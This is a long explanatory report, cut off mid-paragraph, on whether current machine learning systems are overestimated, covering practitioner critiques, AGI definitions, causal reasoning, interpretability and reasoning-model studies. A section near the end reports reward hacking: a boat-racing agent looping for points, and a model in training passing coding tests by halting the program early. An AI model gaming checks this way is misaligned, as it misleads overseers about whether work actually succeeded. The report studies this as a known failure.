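# Are current machine learning systems overestimated? What practitioners say about their limits and about forecasts of general intelligence

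## What the claim says and where it came from

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, film recommendations, speech recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it. Around 2012, neural networks, which are models loosely inspired by the brain, overtook older methods of labelling images. Heavy investment followed, along with many predictions that machines will soon match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Most writers call that prospect artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

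Many engineers who work with the technology think these predictions are badly mistaken. They describe machine learning systems as narrow tools for categorisation and optimisation that work only under controlled conditions. This narrow-tool view owes much of its authority to the practitioners who hold it, meaning people who build, deploy or maintain such systems, as distinct from commentators and investors. But "current systems" meant image classifiers and recommendation engines in 2016, and by 2026 it meant language models that write software and operate a computer, so a claim about current systems that was true in one year can be false in another.

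Five claims make up the view:

1. Machine learning systems only categorise and optimise. They map an input to an output, and training adjusts numbers until the mapping scores well; they do not reason or understand.
2. They need controlled conditions. Their performance holds while the data resemble those of their training and falls when the data change.
3. They are narrow. A system built for one task is of little or no use for another.
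4. They are unreliable. Even at their own task they fail often enough, and with little enough warning, that a person has to check the output.
5. General intelligence is therefore far off.

The strongest version of this view combines these claims into one argument. Training fits a system to past examples, so the system has nothing to rely on when conditions no longer resemble them. Little carries over from one task to the next, so each new task needs new data and engineering. The system gives no warning when it makes an error, so people have to stay involved. On this view, more data and larger models produce better tools of the same kind but don't lead to a machine with a person's general abilities.

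A critic can reject any of these links and still accept the rest. For example, a system trained only by optimisation could still develop broad abilities if its objective requires them. The claim about general intelligence is a forecast, while the other four describe systems at a given date and tests can settle them. Someone who accepts every present limit can still reject the forecast if they expect engineers to remove those limits soon.

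### The parts of a machine learning system

In a simple spam filter, for example, the model is a mathematical function with one adjustable number, called a weight, for each word. The weight is positive if the word makes spam more likely and negative if it makes spam less likely. For each message, the program adds up the weights of the words and converts the sum into a probability *p* that the message is spam.

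The training data might be 100,000 old emails, each of which a person has marked as spam or legitimate. Training on examples paired with correct answers is called supervised learning. The weights start out arbitrary, so the model's probabilities are worthless at first. The engineer chooses a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If a message is spam and the model outputs *p* = 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11; if it outputs *p* = 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The loss for the confident mistake is more than twenty times the loss for the confident correct answer. The training program computes the average loss over the emails, works out which way to change each weight to lower it, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and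 repeats this many times.

A low loss on the training emails is weak evidence that the model will work on new ones, because a model with many weights can fit quirks found only in those messages. The engineer therefore keeps some of the marked emails out of training as a test set and counts the model's errors on them afterwards. If the count is low enough, the company deploys the filter by putting the model on a mail server where real users rely on it.

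Once in use, the filter receives mail that doesn't come from the collection used to train and test it. Spammers reword their messages until some get through, or a new bank starts sending password notices that look like fraud. Engineers call such a difference between training data and the data a system meets in use a distribution shift. The filter contains only word weights, so it has no other knowledge to draw on when this happens, and it can't assess a suspicious phone call. Years of maintaining systems like this one could easily lead someone to the narrow-tool view.

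Developers first train a language model by next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word or word fragment of a text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody needs to label the examples, and the loss can be the same negative logarithm as in the spam filter. The resulting model can summarise, translate, answer questions or draft a program from instructions in ordinary language, whereas a developer building filters would have needed a separate data set and model for each job. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outcomes of a system's own actions, such as whether a program it wrote runs correctly. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system, and the harness is the software around the model that supplies those tools, along with memory and instructions. An agent's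 wrong step can spoil all the steps that build on it, whereas a mistake by the spam filter misplaces only one email.

### Deployed systems in the 2010s, and the first statements of the view

Ten years ago most deployed machine learning resembled the filter. Search engines ranked pages and labeled photographs. Online shops recommended products, banks scored card payments for fraud risk, and retailers forecast demand to order stock. Each system took one kind of record and returned a label, a score or a quantity, and ordinary software and people did the rest.

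In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, Andrew Ng (2016) told business executives that almost all recent progress in AI was of one type, in which software trained by supervised learning takes some input A and quickly produces some simple response B. Ng had been the founding lead of the Google Brain research team and then ran a group of about 1,200 people at the Chinese search company Baidu. He wrote that such software needed a lot of data, such as tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures for a photo tagger, or tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio for a speech recogniser. His rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it, either immediately or in the near future. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit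 a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts.

This rule gives a sufficient condition for automation, but does not imply that tasks which take longer are out of reach. Only that stronger claim would support the narrow-tool view, and Ng did not make it. He thought input-to-output software would transform many industries. He was agnostic about higher levels of machine intelligence, since a breakthrough might well come but there was "still no clear path yet to this goal".

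The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and founded several robot companies, was harsher. Brooks (2017) listed seven ways of thinking that lead people to mistaken predictions about AI. One is to see a machine perform a task and assume it has the competence a human would need to do the same. When a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, a listener rightly assumes that the stranger also knows the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far one flies, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any of those questions. Brooks argued that the inference fails for machines because they are "incredibly narrow in what they can do".

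He also gave reasons from engineering practice. He wrote that machine learning was brittle and that every new problem domain required special code to process the inputs, special training data and a custom learning structure. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, could not cope with a small change in the rules of a game, as a good human player can. Narrow systems were still useful, partly because their users made up for the errors. A search engine shows several results and lets a person choose, so a good answer only has to appear among the first five or so.

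Some of this is out of date. Chatbots that accept images now answer questions like those about the Frisbee, and one general model does work for which engineers in 2017 would have built many separate models. Brooks also said that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the coding abilities of its model Claude with those of the firm's top software engineers. Amodei has a product to sell, but even if she greatly overstates Claude's abilities, Brooks's statement is no longer true.

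The most widely discussed early text was "Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", an essay by Michael Jordan, a statistician and leading academic authority on machine learning. It appeared on Medium in 2018 and in the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. According to The Institute (2021), a publication of the engineers' association IEEE, Jordan argued that computers had become very good at low-level pattern recognition, which people could in principle do themselves but only at great cost. He said the systems did not reason or think at a high level, form semantic representations as humans do, or pursue long-term goals, and that for the foreseeable future they would not match humans in reasoning abstractly about real situations. He wrote this before ChatGPT and agents, and later systems have cast the most doubt on his claims about reasoning and goals.

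Jordan mainly wanted an engineering discipline for systems that combine data, computation and people, and he explained the need with a story that doesn't involve AI. *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes it at length. During his wife's pregnancy, an ultrasound scan showed white spots around the heart of the fetus. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and put the risk at one in 20. A definitive test carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the Down syndrome figure to a British study from a decade earlier and noticed that the hospital's scanner had a higher resolution than the one in the study, so the spots were probably noise. The geneticist replied that this explained a rise in diagnoses since the new machine had arrived. The couple declined the test,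 and the child was healthy. The statistics were sound for the study's scanner but failed when the hospital applied them to scans from a different machine. This is effectively a distribution shift, and it remains the best illustration in the early literature of the claim about controlled conditions.

The journal printed eleven commentaries with the essay. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, Barbara Grosz (2019) endorsed the call for an engineering discipline and for systems that "work as claimed", but said Jordan had left out a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering problem. David Donoho went further in playing down AI's achievements. In the passage that Conversable Economist reproduces, he argues that the decade's successes came from people recording their own decisions, which machines then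 reuse on new cases. He called this "recycled intelligence" and thought it risky to rely on, because the recycled decisions may be systematically wrong. Neil Lawrence (2019), who worked at Amazon, similarly concluded in *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap* that the field had achieved a breakthrough in emulating intelligence but was nowhere near understanding it.

Stephen Hanson, a neuroscientist who had worked on neural networks since their early days, disagreed outright with Jordan and declared in the title of his reply that the revolution had arrived. The two debated in June 2021, and AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) contains the transcript. Hanson recalled Google researchers at a conference, probably in 2017, whose translation system worked remarkably well although they had built in no grammar and consulted no linguist. Jordan doubted that this would succeed in the real world. Hanson answered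 that it already had, since people were using it in all sorts of situations, and Jordan turned to the question of which companies create new markets. Hanson had the stronger argument on this point, because people use automatic translation on whatever text they choose, not under controlled conditions.

Jordan and Hanson also discussed protein folding. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made a large advance in predicting the shapes of proteins. Jordan praised it as good science and a real contribution to knowledge, but denied that it was AI, calling it "optimization and biological knowledge brought together in a good engineering way". He and Hanson agreed about what the system had done but disagreed about what to call it, and no test result could have settled that. Disputes over the claim that systems "only" optimise are often disagreements about terms like this one.

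### Three senses of "overestimated"

People who say that the public overestimates AI may be comparing expectations with any of three things.

The claim that current machine learning systems are overestimated may mean that they perform worse when tested than people expect. Anyone who thought in 2017 that an image labeller knew how far a Frisbee flies overestimated it in this sense, and one question would have revealed the mistake. The claim may also mean that products are less useful in daily work than buyers and the public expect, or that general intelligence is further away than people think.

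A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Suppose a bank buys a fraud detector that performs as well in use as it did in testing, but the managers find that they still need all their human reviewers. The engineer who runs it can say that the bank overestimated its usefulness while fully accepting the test scores and having no opinion about AGI. Ng told executives in a 2016 article that the media had exaggerated the powers of AI and that nobody had a clear path to higher intelligence, but also that the commercial effects would be very large. Someone can also expect AGI within a few years because progress is fast, and still find this year's products disappointing.

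In 2017 Brooks argued that people were overestimating AI in the short term, as they had in the 1960s and 1980s, and most likely underestimating it in the long term. His recent writing also treats AI's usefulness separately from how well models do in tests. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from July 2026, he granted that the taxi company Waymo appears to have delivered self-driving cars, but counted three separate groups of people who step in when the cars need help. A month later, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argued that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely.

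The same scheme covers underestimation. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 may underestimate how well 2026 models do on tests, while their employer may expect too much of the AI product it has just bought.

### What counts as general intelligence

How near general intelligence is depends on what the term means. *Pathways to AGI* notes that there is no agreed definition, and that many definitions come from the companies whose products they would be used to certify. This report's working definition is the ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks. Forecasters use several more specific definitions.

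One common target is high-level machine intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) takes its definition from an expert survey by Müller and Bostrom: machines that can practise most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person. A similar definition uses economic value instead of professions and requires a system to be able to do most of the work that people get paid for. The "Levels of AGI" framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind drops the single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the framework separates depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers).

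Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and well developed as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, following a standard psychological theory of human abilities, and adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. The domains include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term memory and visual processing. The AGI score is the simple average of the ten results, and 100% means AGI. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports scores of 27% for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 58% for GPT-5, its August 2025 successor. The gains were uneven. Auditory processing rose from 0 to 60 and visual processing from 0 to 40, while speed stayed at 30. The same paper criticizes the averaging because a strong domain can hide the complete absence of another ability.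 A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90%.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families and finds a weakness in each. Some are based on how many tasks a system can do, without accounting for the resources each task takes. Others are based on whether a system can transfer its skills to new tasks, but don't specify whether it may be retrained in between. Lists of required abilities, such as the ten domains, are never complete. Definitions that name a single mechanism behind all intelligence tend to be too abstract to test.

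Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition used. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Bubeck and colleagues argued that GPT-4 showed a form of general intelligence because it solved novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 scores 27% on the ten-domain test. Amodei has suggested that some of today's commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard, which requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, and identifies long-term memory storage as a prominent gap. A future system that did an accountant's whole job using written notes, but retained nothing else from one week to the next, would meet the Müller and Bostrom survey's standard for that profession but score below 100% on the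 ten-domain test.

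## Categorisation and optimisation: what training does and what it implies

Engineers who say that machine learning systems only categorise and optimise are largely right about how developers train them. But to learn what a trained system can do, researchers have to find out what the network computes, because a description of its training isn't enough.

### The training objectives

A classifier takes an input *x* and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. If there are *N* training examples, and *y*ᵢ is the right class for the input *x*ᵢ, the average loss is

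*L* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to class *y* for input *x*. The loss would be zero if the classifier gave every right answer a probability of 1.

A language model works on tokens, which are the words and word fragments into which software splits a text. For a text of *T* tokens *w*₁, *w*₂, …, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)

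Engineers call this the cross-entropy on the next token. It is the same formula, with the text so far as the input, the vocabulary as the classes, and the token that comes next as the right class. A language model is therefore formally a classifier, and every position in every training text gives it a labelled example.

To write an answer, the program picks a token according to this classifier's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵ possible outcomes after one step and 10¹⁰ after two. An answer of 500 tokens, which is less than a page, is one of (10⁵)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences.

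"Categorisation" here involves far more possible outputs than the word usually suggests. The spam filter sorts messages into a few categories, but a translation, a proof or a computer program is a sequence of tokens, and any training set can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. The number of possible outputs isn't evidence of intelligence, though, because a program that picked tokens at random would have just as many.

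Reinforcement learning replaces the right answer with a score. The model produces a complete output *y* for a task *x*, and a reward function gives it a number *R*(*x*, *y*), such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training tries to maximise the average reward

*J* = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], with *y* drawn from the model's own probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*)

where E stands for the average over tasks and over the outputs that the model generates. If the model solves a task in 20 out of 100 attempts, *J* for that task is 0.2. A common method makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The calculation resembles next-token training, but the text comes from the model and the reward determines how much each attempt counts.

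The model can therefore learn solutions that nobody has written down. The reward also depends on the whole output, so training can favour an unusual first step if it leads to a working result. But if every attempt fails, every reward is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, had this problem when he tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In the interview Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he says the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never gets a reward. Developers now start from a language model, which already gets enough right for the rewards to be useful.

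### The argument from curve fitting

People who say that machine learning is "just curve fitting" usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. Training adjusts a function until it fits the data, much as a statistician fits a curve to points on a graph.
2. A fitted function captures only associations, meaning which things tend to occur together in the data.
3. Reasoning about what would happen if someone acted differently requires knowledge of causes, which associations don't provide.
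4. A trained system therefore cannot reason.

The best version comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who helped develop the mathematics of cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorted questions into three levels. The lowest is association, written *P*(*y* | *x*), which concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. A shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, written *P*(*y* | *do*(*x*)), which concerns what happens if someone acts, for example by doubling the price of toothpaste. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether a headache that stopped after an aspirin would have stopped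 without it.

According to Pearl, a question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. For example, suppose a hospital has 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and its doctors give a drug to 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Among the mild cases, 18 of the 20 who take the drug recover, as do 64 of the 80 who don't. Among the severe cases, 40 of the 80 who take it recover, as do 8 of the 20 who don't. Overall, 58% of patients recover with the drug and 72% without it. The drug looks harmful because the doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients, but it raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups. If every patient took it, 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones would recover, which is 70% overall. If nobody took it, 60% would recover.

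Now suppose that the doctors chose patients at random, the nurses recorded severity after the treatment, and the drug was making people severely ill. The records would contain the same numbers, but 58% of patients would recover if everyone got the drug, and 72% would recover if nobody did. More records of the same kind would never show which situation the hospital was in. Someone has to know how severity and treatment are related, or run an experiment.

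Pearl concluded that, whatever its objective, a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the same argument to today's systems. It calls going beyond that level mathematically impossible for them, even with more data or a larger model, and attributes any apparent causal reasoning to regularities in the training data.

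The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a system that has only passive observations and no causal knowledge. A language model's observations are sentences, many of which describe experiments or discuss what would have happened otherwise. If a medical article says that researchers gave aspirin to a random half of their patients, a model that predicts the next sentence well has to predict the result of an intervention. This is formally an association between pieces of text, but it carries information from a higher level.

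Pearl has accepted this point. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still at the first level, and Pearl replied that the restrictions no longer held, "because the data is text". He had tried ChatGPT on an example from a book he wrote with Mackenzie, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal. Pearl asked what would have happened if one soldier had not fired. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the other soldier would have fired.

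Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues tested the same generation of models more systematically. Methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 97% on working out which of two things causes the other and 92% on counterfactual questions, 13 and 20 points above earlier methods. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that such models have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but still consider his theory of causation valuable.

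Pearl made a weaker claim when he told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that a user who posed a problem with the same structure about inoculations would have to prompt it again from scratch. This claim is about how one 2023 system generalises, and it needs to be tested separately on each new system. Pearl also still has doubts about larger models. *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) reproduces a summary of his views, in which he objects that language models never get a hospital's raw data on treatments, only what doctors wrote about those treatments, and the doctors already understood how diseases work. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could find new causes from text alone, but a much weaker reason to say that it can't reason about known ones. People also learn a great deal about causes from books, as Pearl said in 2023.

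Reinforcement learning is another exception, because a system that acts and sees the results gets information about interventions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning at the level of association and multi-armed bandits, which are programs that try several options to learn which gives the best results, at the level of intervention. Pearl placed reinforcement learning between the two, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but he thinks that without a causal model it can't infer anything about a move it has never tried, or predict the effect of combining two actions. The training objective isn't enough to tell whether a network has acquired such a model, because that depends on the network's internal workings.

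### What an objective leaves open

Suppose a developer trains a network to predict the token after sums such as "37 + 58 =". If the training data contain only numbers below 100, there are 10,000 possible sums, and a large network could store all the answers. With numbers of up to 20 digits there are about 10⁴⁰ sums, so storing them is impossible, and a network that does well on new ones must have some procedure for adding. The loss function is the same in both cases, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find a correct procedure. The network may learn rules of thumb that work for most of the sums in its data and fail on the rest.

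So a model trained to predict doesn't necessarily use only superficial patterns. Karpathy thinks next-token training does two largely separate things. The network picks up knowledge from the internet, and it develops "little circuits and algorithms" for tasks such as learning from examples in a prompt. He suspects models rely too much on the knowledge, and says agents are not very good at things unlike anything on the internet. He would like developers to remove some of the knowledge and keep the algorithms. His view is consistent with both real problem-solving inside the network and many of the failures practitioners see.

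### Evidence of internal models

Some of the earliest evidence came from the board game Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, which could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity with high accuracy. When the researchers altered the activity that represented particular squares, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. So the network kept track of the game and used that information to choose a move, rather than merely memorising which moves tend to follow which.

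At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they broke down the network's activity on a given prompt into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features activate others. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, a result that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review* singles out as convincing. This shows that the network was using the intermediate step of identifying the state to reach its answer.

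The summary in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also reports that, when writing rhyming verse, the model identifies possible rhyme words before it begins a line, then writes a line that leads up to one of them. Such planning can reduce the training loss, even though the loss is calculated one token at a time and has no term for planning. A human poet who has a rhyme in mind chooses the earlier words to fit it, so a network that anticipates the rhyme will predict those words better too.

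The tracing work also gives sceptics some evidence. *how a llm thinks* reports that when the researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers, its explanation didn't match the process they had traced. In another case, the model started from the answer it was supposed to reach and then produced steps leading to it. A reader of Anthropic's post on the research, *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, pointed out that this is the same ability as planning a rhyme. A model's explanation of its reasoning is thus poor evidence of how it reasons, whether the explanation looks impressive or foolish.

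Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, said in IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* that the structures "look a lot like associative memory". In the Dallas example, the network combines a stored link from Dallas to Texas with another from Texas to Austin to answer a question, and the Sacramento result shows that it can combine other links in the same way. Someone who thinks that models only recall things could still call this association, but then association can do at least some simple reasoning. The examples, which come from researchers at the company that makes the model, show that such computation happens in particular cases, but not how often it happens or whether it continues over the hundreds of steps that a long task requires.

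### A network that predicts orbits

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment on predicting planetary orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many things besides orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that could predict orbits as Kepler did had also learned Newton's law.

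They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network to choose the right bin, using the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

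The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. Next they trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's formula is *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple comparison method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

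Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello, where their networks chose a legal move more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained the networks on small new tasks, the networks often treated different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. Networks trained to draw the board often got pieces wrong, but the boards they drew still allowed the right set of legal moves. Training had taught the networks roughly as much about the board as they needed to keep the loss low.

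This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello work, which used a probe to show that the network contains information about the board. The newer test measures how consistently the network relies on that information when it learns something else. The information did help on the task of saying which colour had more pieces, where a network that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The network seems to have learned a real but partial model of the world.

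The study included a small test of commercial models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor, even though the models had been trained on a great deal of physics text. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems, so it deserves much less weight than the main experiment.

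Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the design of the network. The network represents each of the 7,000 bins with a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. They found that the original network had learned this only roughly. Without a planet's exact position, the network can't work out the planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to compute the force.

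They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. With these changes and a long history of positions, the network learned a version of Kepler's solution, fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it. When they gave it only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force instead. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's position now and a moment ago are enough to work out where it will be next.

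Both networks learned to predict the next position, but they differed in how far back their input went and ended up with different computations. This is direct evidence that the objective alone doesn't determine what a network learns. The result offers less support for the hope that networks will discover unknown laws, because the researchers already knew Newton's law when they chose their changes, and they used idealised orbits of a single planet. A scientist studying something new might not know which restriction to impose.

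### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple and the most widely discussed sceptical paper of 2025, tested the behaviour of reasoning models instead of their internal workings. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The researchers gave puzzles to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this written reasoning, to the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3, and to OpenAI's o3-mini. They chose puzzles so that they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a simulator.

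One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and ten take at least 1,023. The others involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together. The models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

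On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As the reasoning models approached this point, they wrote less working, although they were well below their output limit. When the researchers put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may not have seen many during training.

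*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen acknowledges was written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, identified a serious mistake. The Apple team had counted it as an error when models failed to solve river puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution because the boat holds only three people. The reply also quoted a model that broke off a list of Tower of Hanoi moves to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although he admits that he ran too few trials for a reliable figure.

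The mistake about the river puzzles invalidates the results on those puzzles, but Lawsen's other points don't refute the rest of the paper. By his own estimate, a move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a solution for eight disks needs around 2,550. That is far below the limit of 64,000, yet models were already failing at that size. A model could also have memorised the program that solves the puzzle, because it is a standard textbook exercise.

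Small slips might explain much of the collapse. Lawsen notes that a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time would produce a flawless 10,000-token answer only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per token, the chance of a flawless eight-disk solution would be about 8%. But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, since it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong before the 50th with twelve.

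The Apple paper gives good evidence that models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing down every step. It gives much weaker evidence that they could not reason. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and an agent that can run programs doesn't have to write out the moves. The paper acknowledges that its puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. Its finding about familiar and unfamiliar puzzles gives the narrow-tool view stronger support, because it suggests that success depended partly on what the training data happened to contain.

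### When the score is not the goal

Optimisation can also go wrong whether or not a system reasons. Training improves a number that is usually only a proxy for what the developers want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win races, but the reward they used was the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

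Language models do the same with programming tasks. In 2025 OpenAI described a model in training that had learned to pass tests without writing working code, for example by making the program stop before all the tests had run. Any pass received a reward of 1, so training strengthened the trick just as it would have strengthened a real solution. Developers can close such a loophole once they notice it, but the corrected test is still a proxy and may have other loopholes.

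Next-token training has a milder version of the problem. If most texts on a subject repeat the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by giving that mistake a high probability, but a user who asks about it wants the truth.

Practitioners have good reason to worry about this, since a system can score very well and still fail at the job. But it also casts some doubt on the claim that the systems can't reason, because finding a flaw that a test's designers overlooked can take as much problem-solving as the task itself. A more capable model is likely to find more of these flaws.

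## Controlled conditions: what happens when the data change

A model that gets 95% of its test cases right will get about 95% right in use only if the cases there resemble those in the test. Engineers who say that machine learning needs controlled conditions have usually seen accuracy fall when the cases differ. A model that did well in testing can fail in use for several reasons, some much easier to fix than others.

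### The same-distribution assumption

Engineers usually choose the test set at random from the data they collected, so the training and test cases come from the same probability distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input and *y* is the right answer. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed. The error rate on the test set is a good estimate of the error rate on further cases from *P*, but it may be a poor one for cases from a different distribution.

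Deployment can break this assumption in four ways:

- The inputs change while the right answer to any given input stays the same, so *P*(*x*) is different but *P*(*y* | *x*) isn't. The sharper scanner in Jordan's ultrasound story is an example. A model that has learned only from the old kind of image may misjudge the new kind.
- The base rate *P*(*y*) changes, which is the share of cases that have each answer. A clinic that screens everyone sees a smaller proportion of sick people than a specialist hospital, even if the sick people in both look the same.
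- The relation between input and answer changes, so that the same input now has a different right answer. An email asking people to confirm a password might be routine one year and almost always fraud the next.
- People react to the system, as spammers do to a filter. Doctors who receive an alarm order tests and drugs that they wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and their decisions end up in the records that engineers use to check the model.

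A change in the base rate can make a model look broken even though it works exactly as before. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Its developers test it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill. It flags 450 of the 500 ill people and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of the people it flags are ill.

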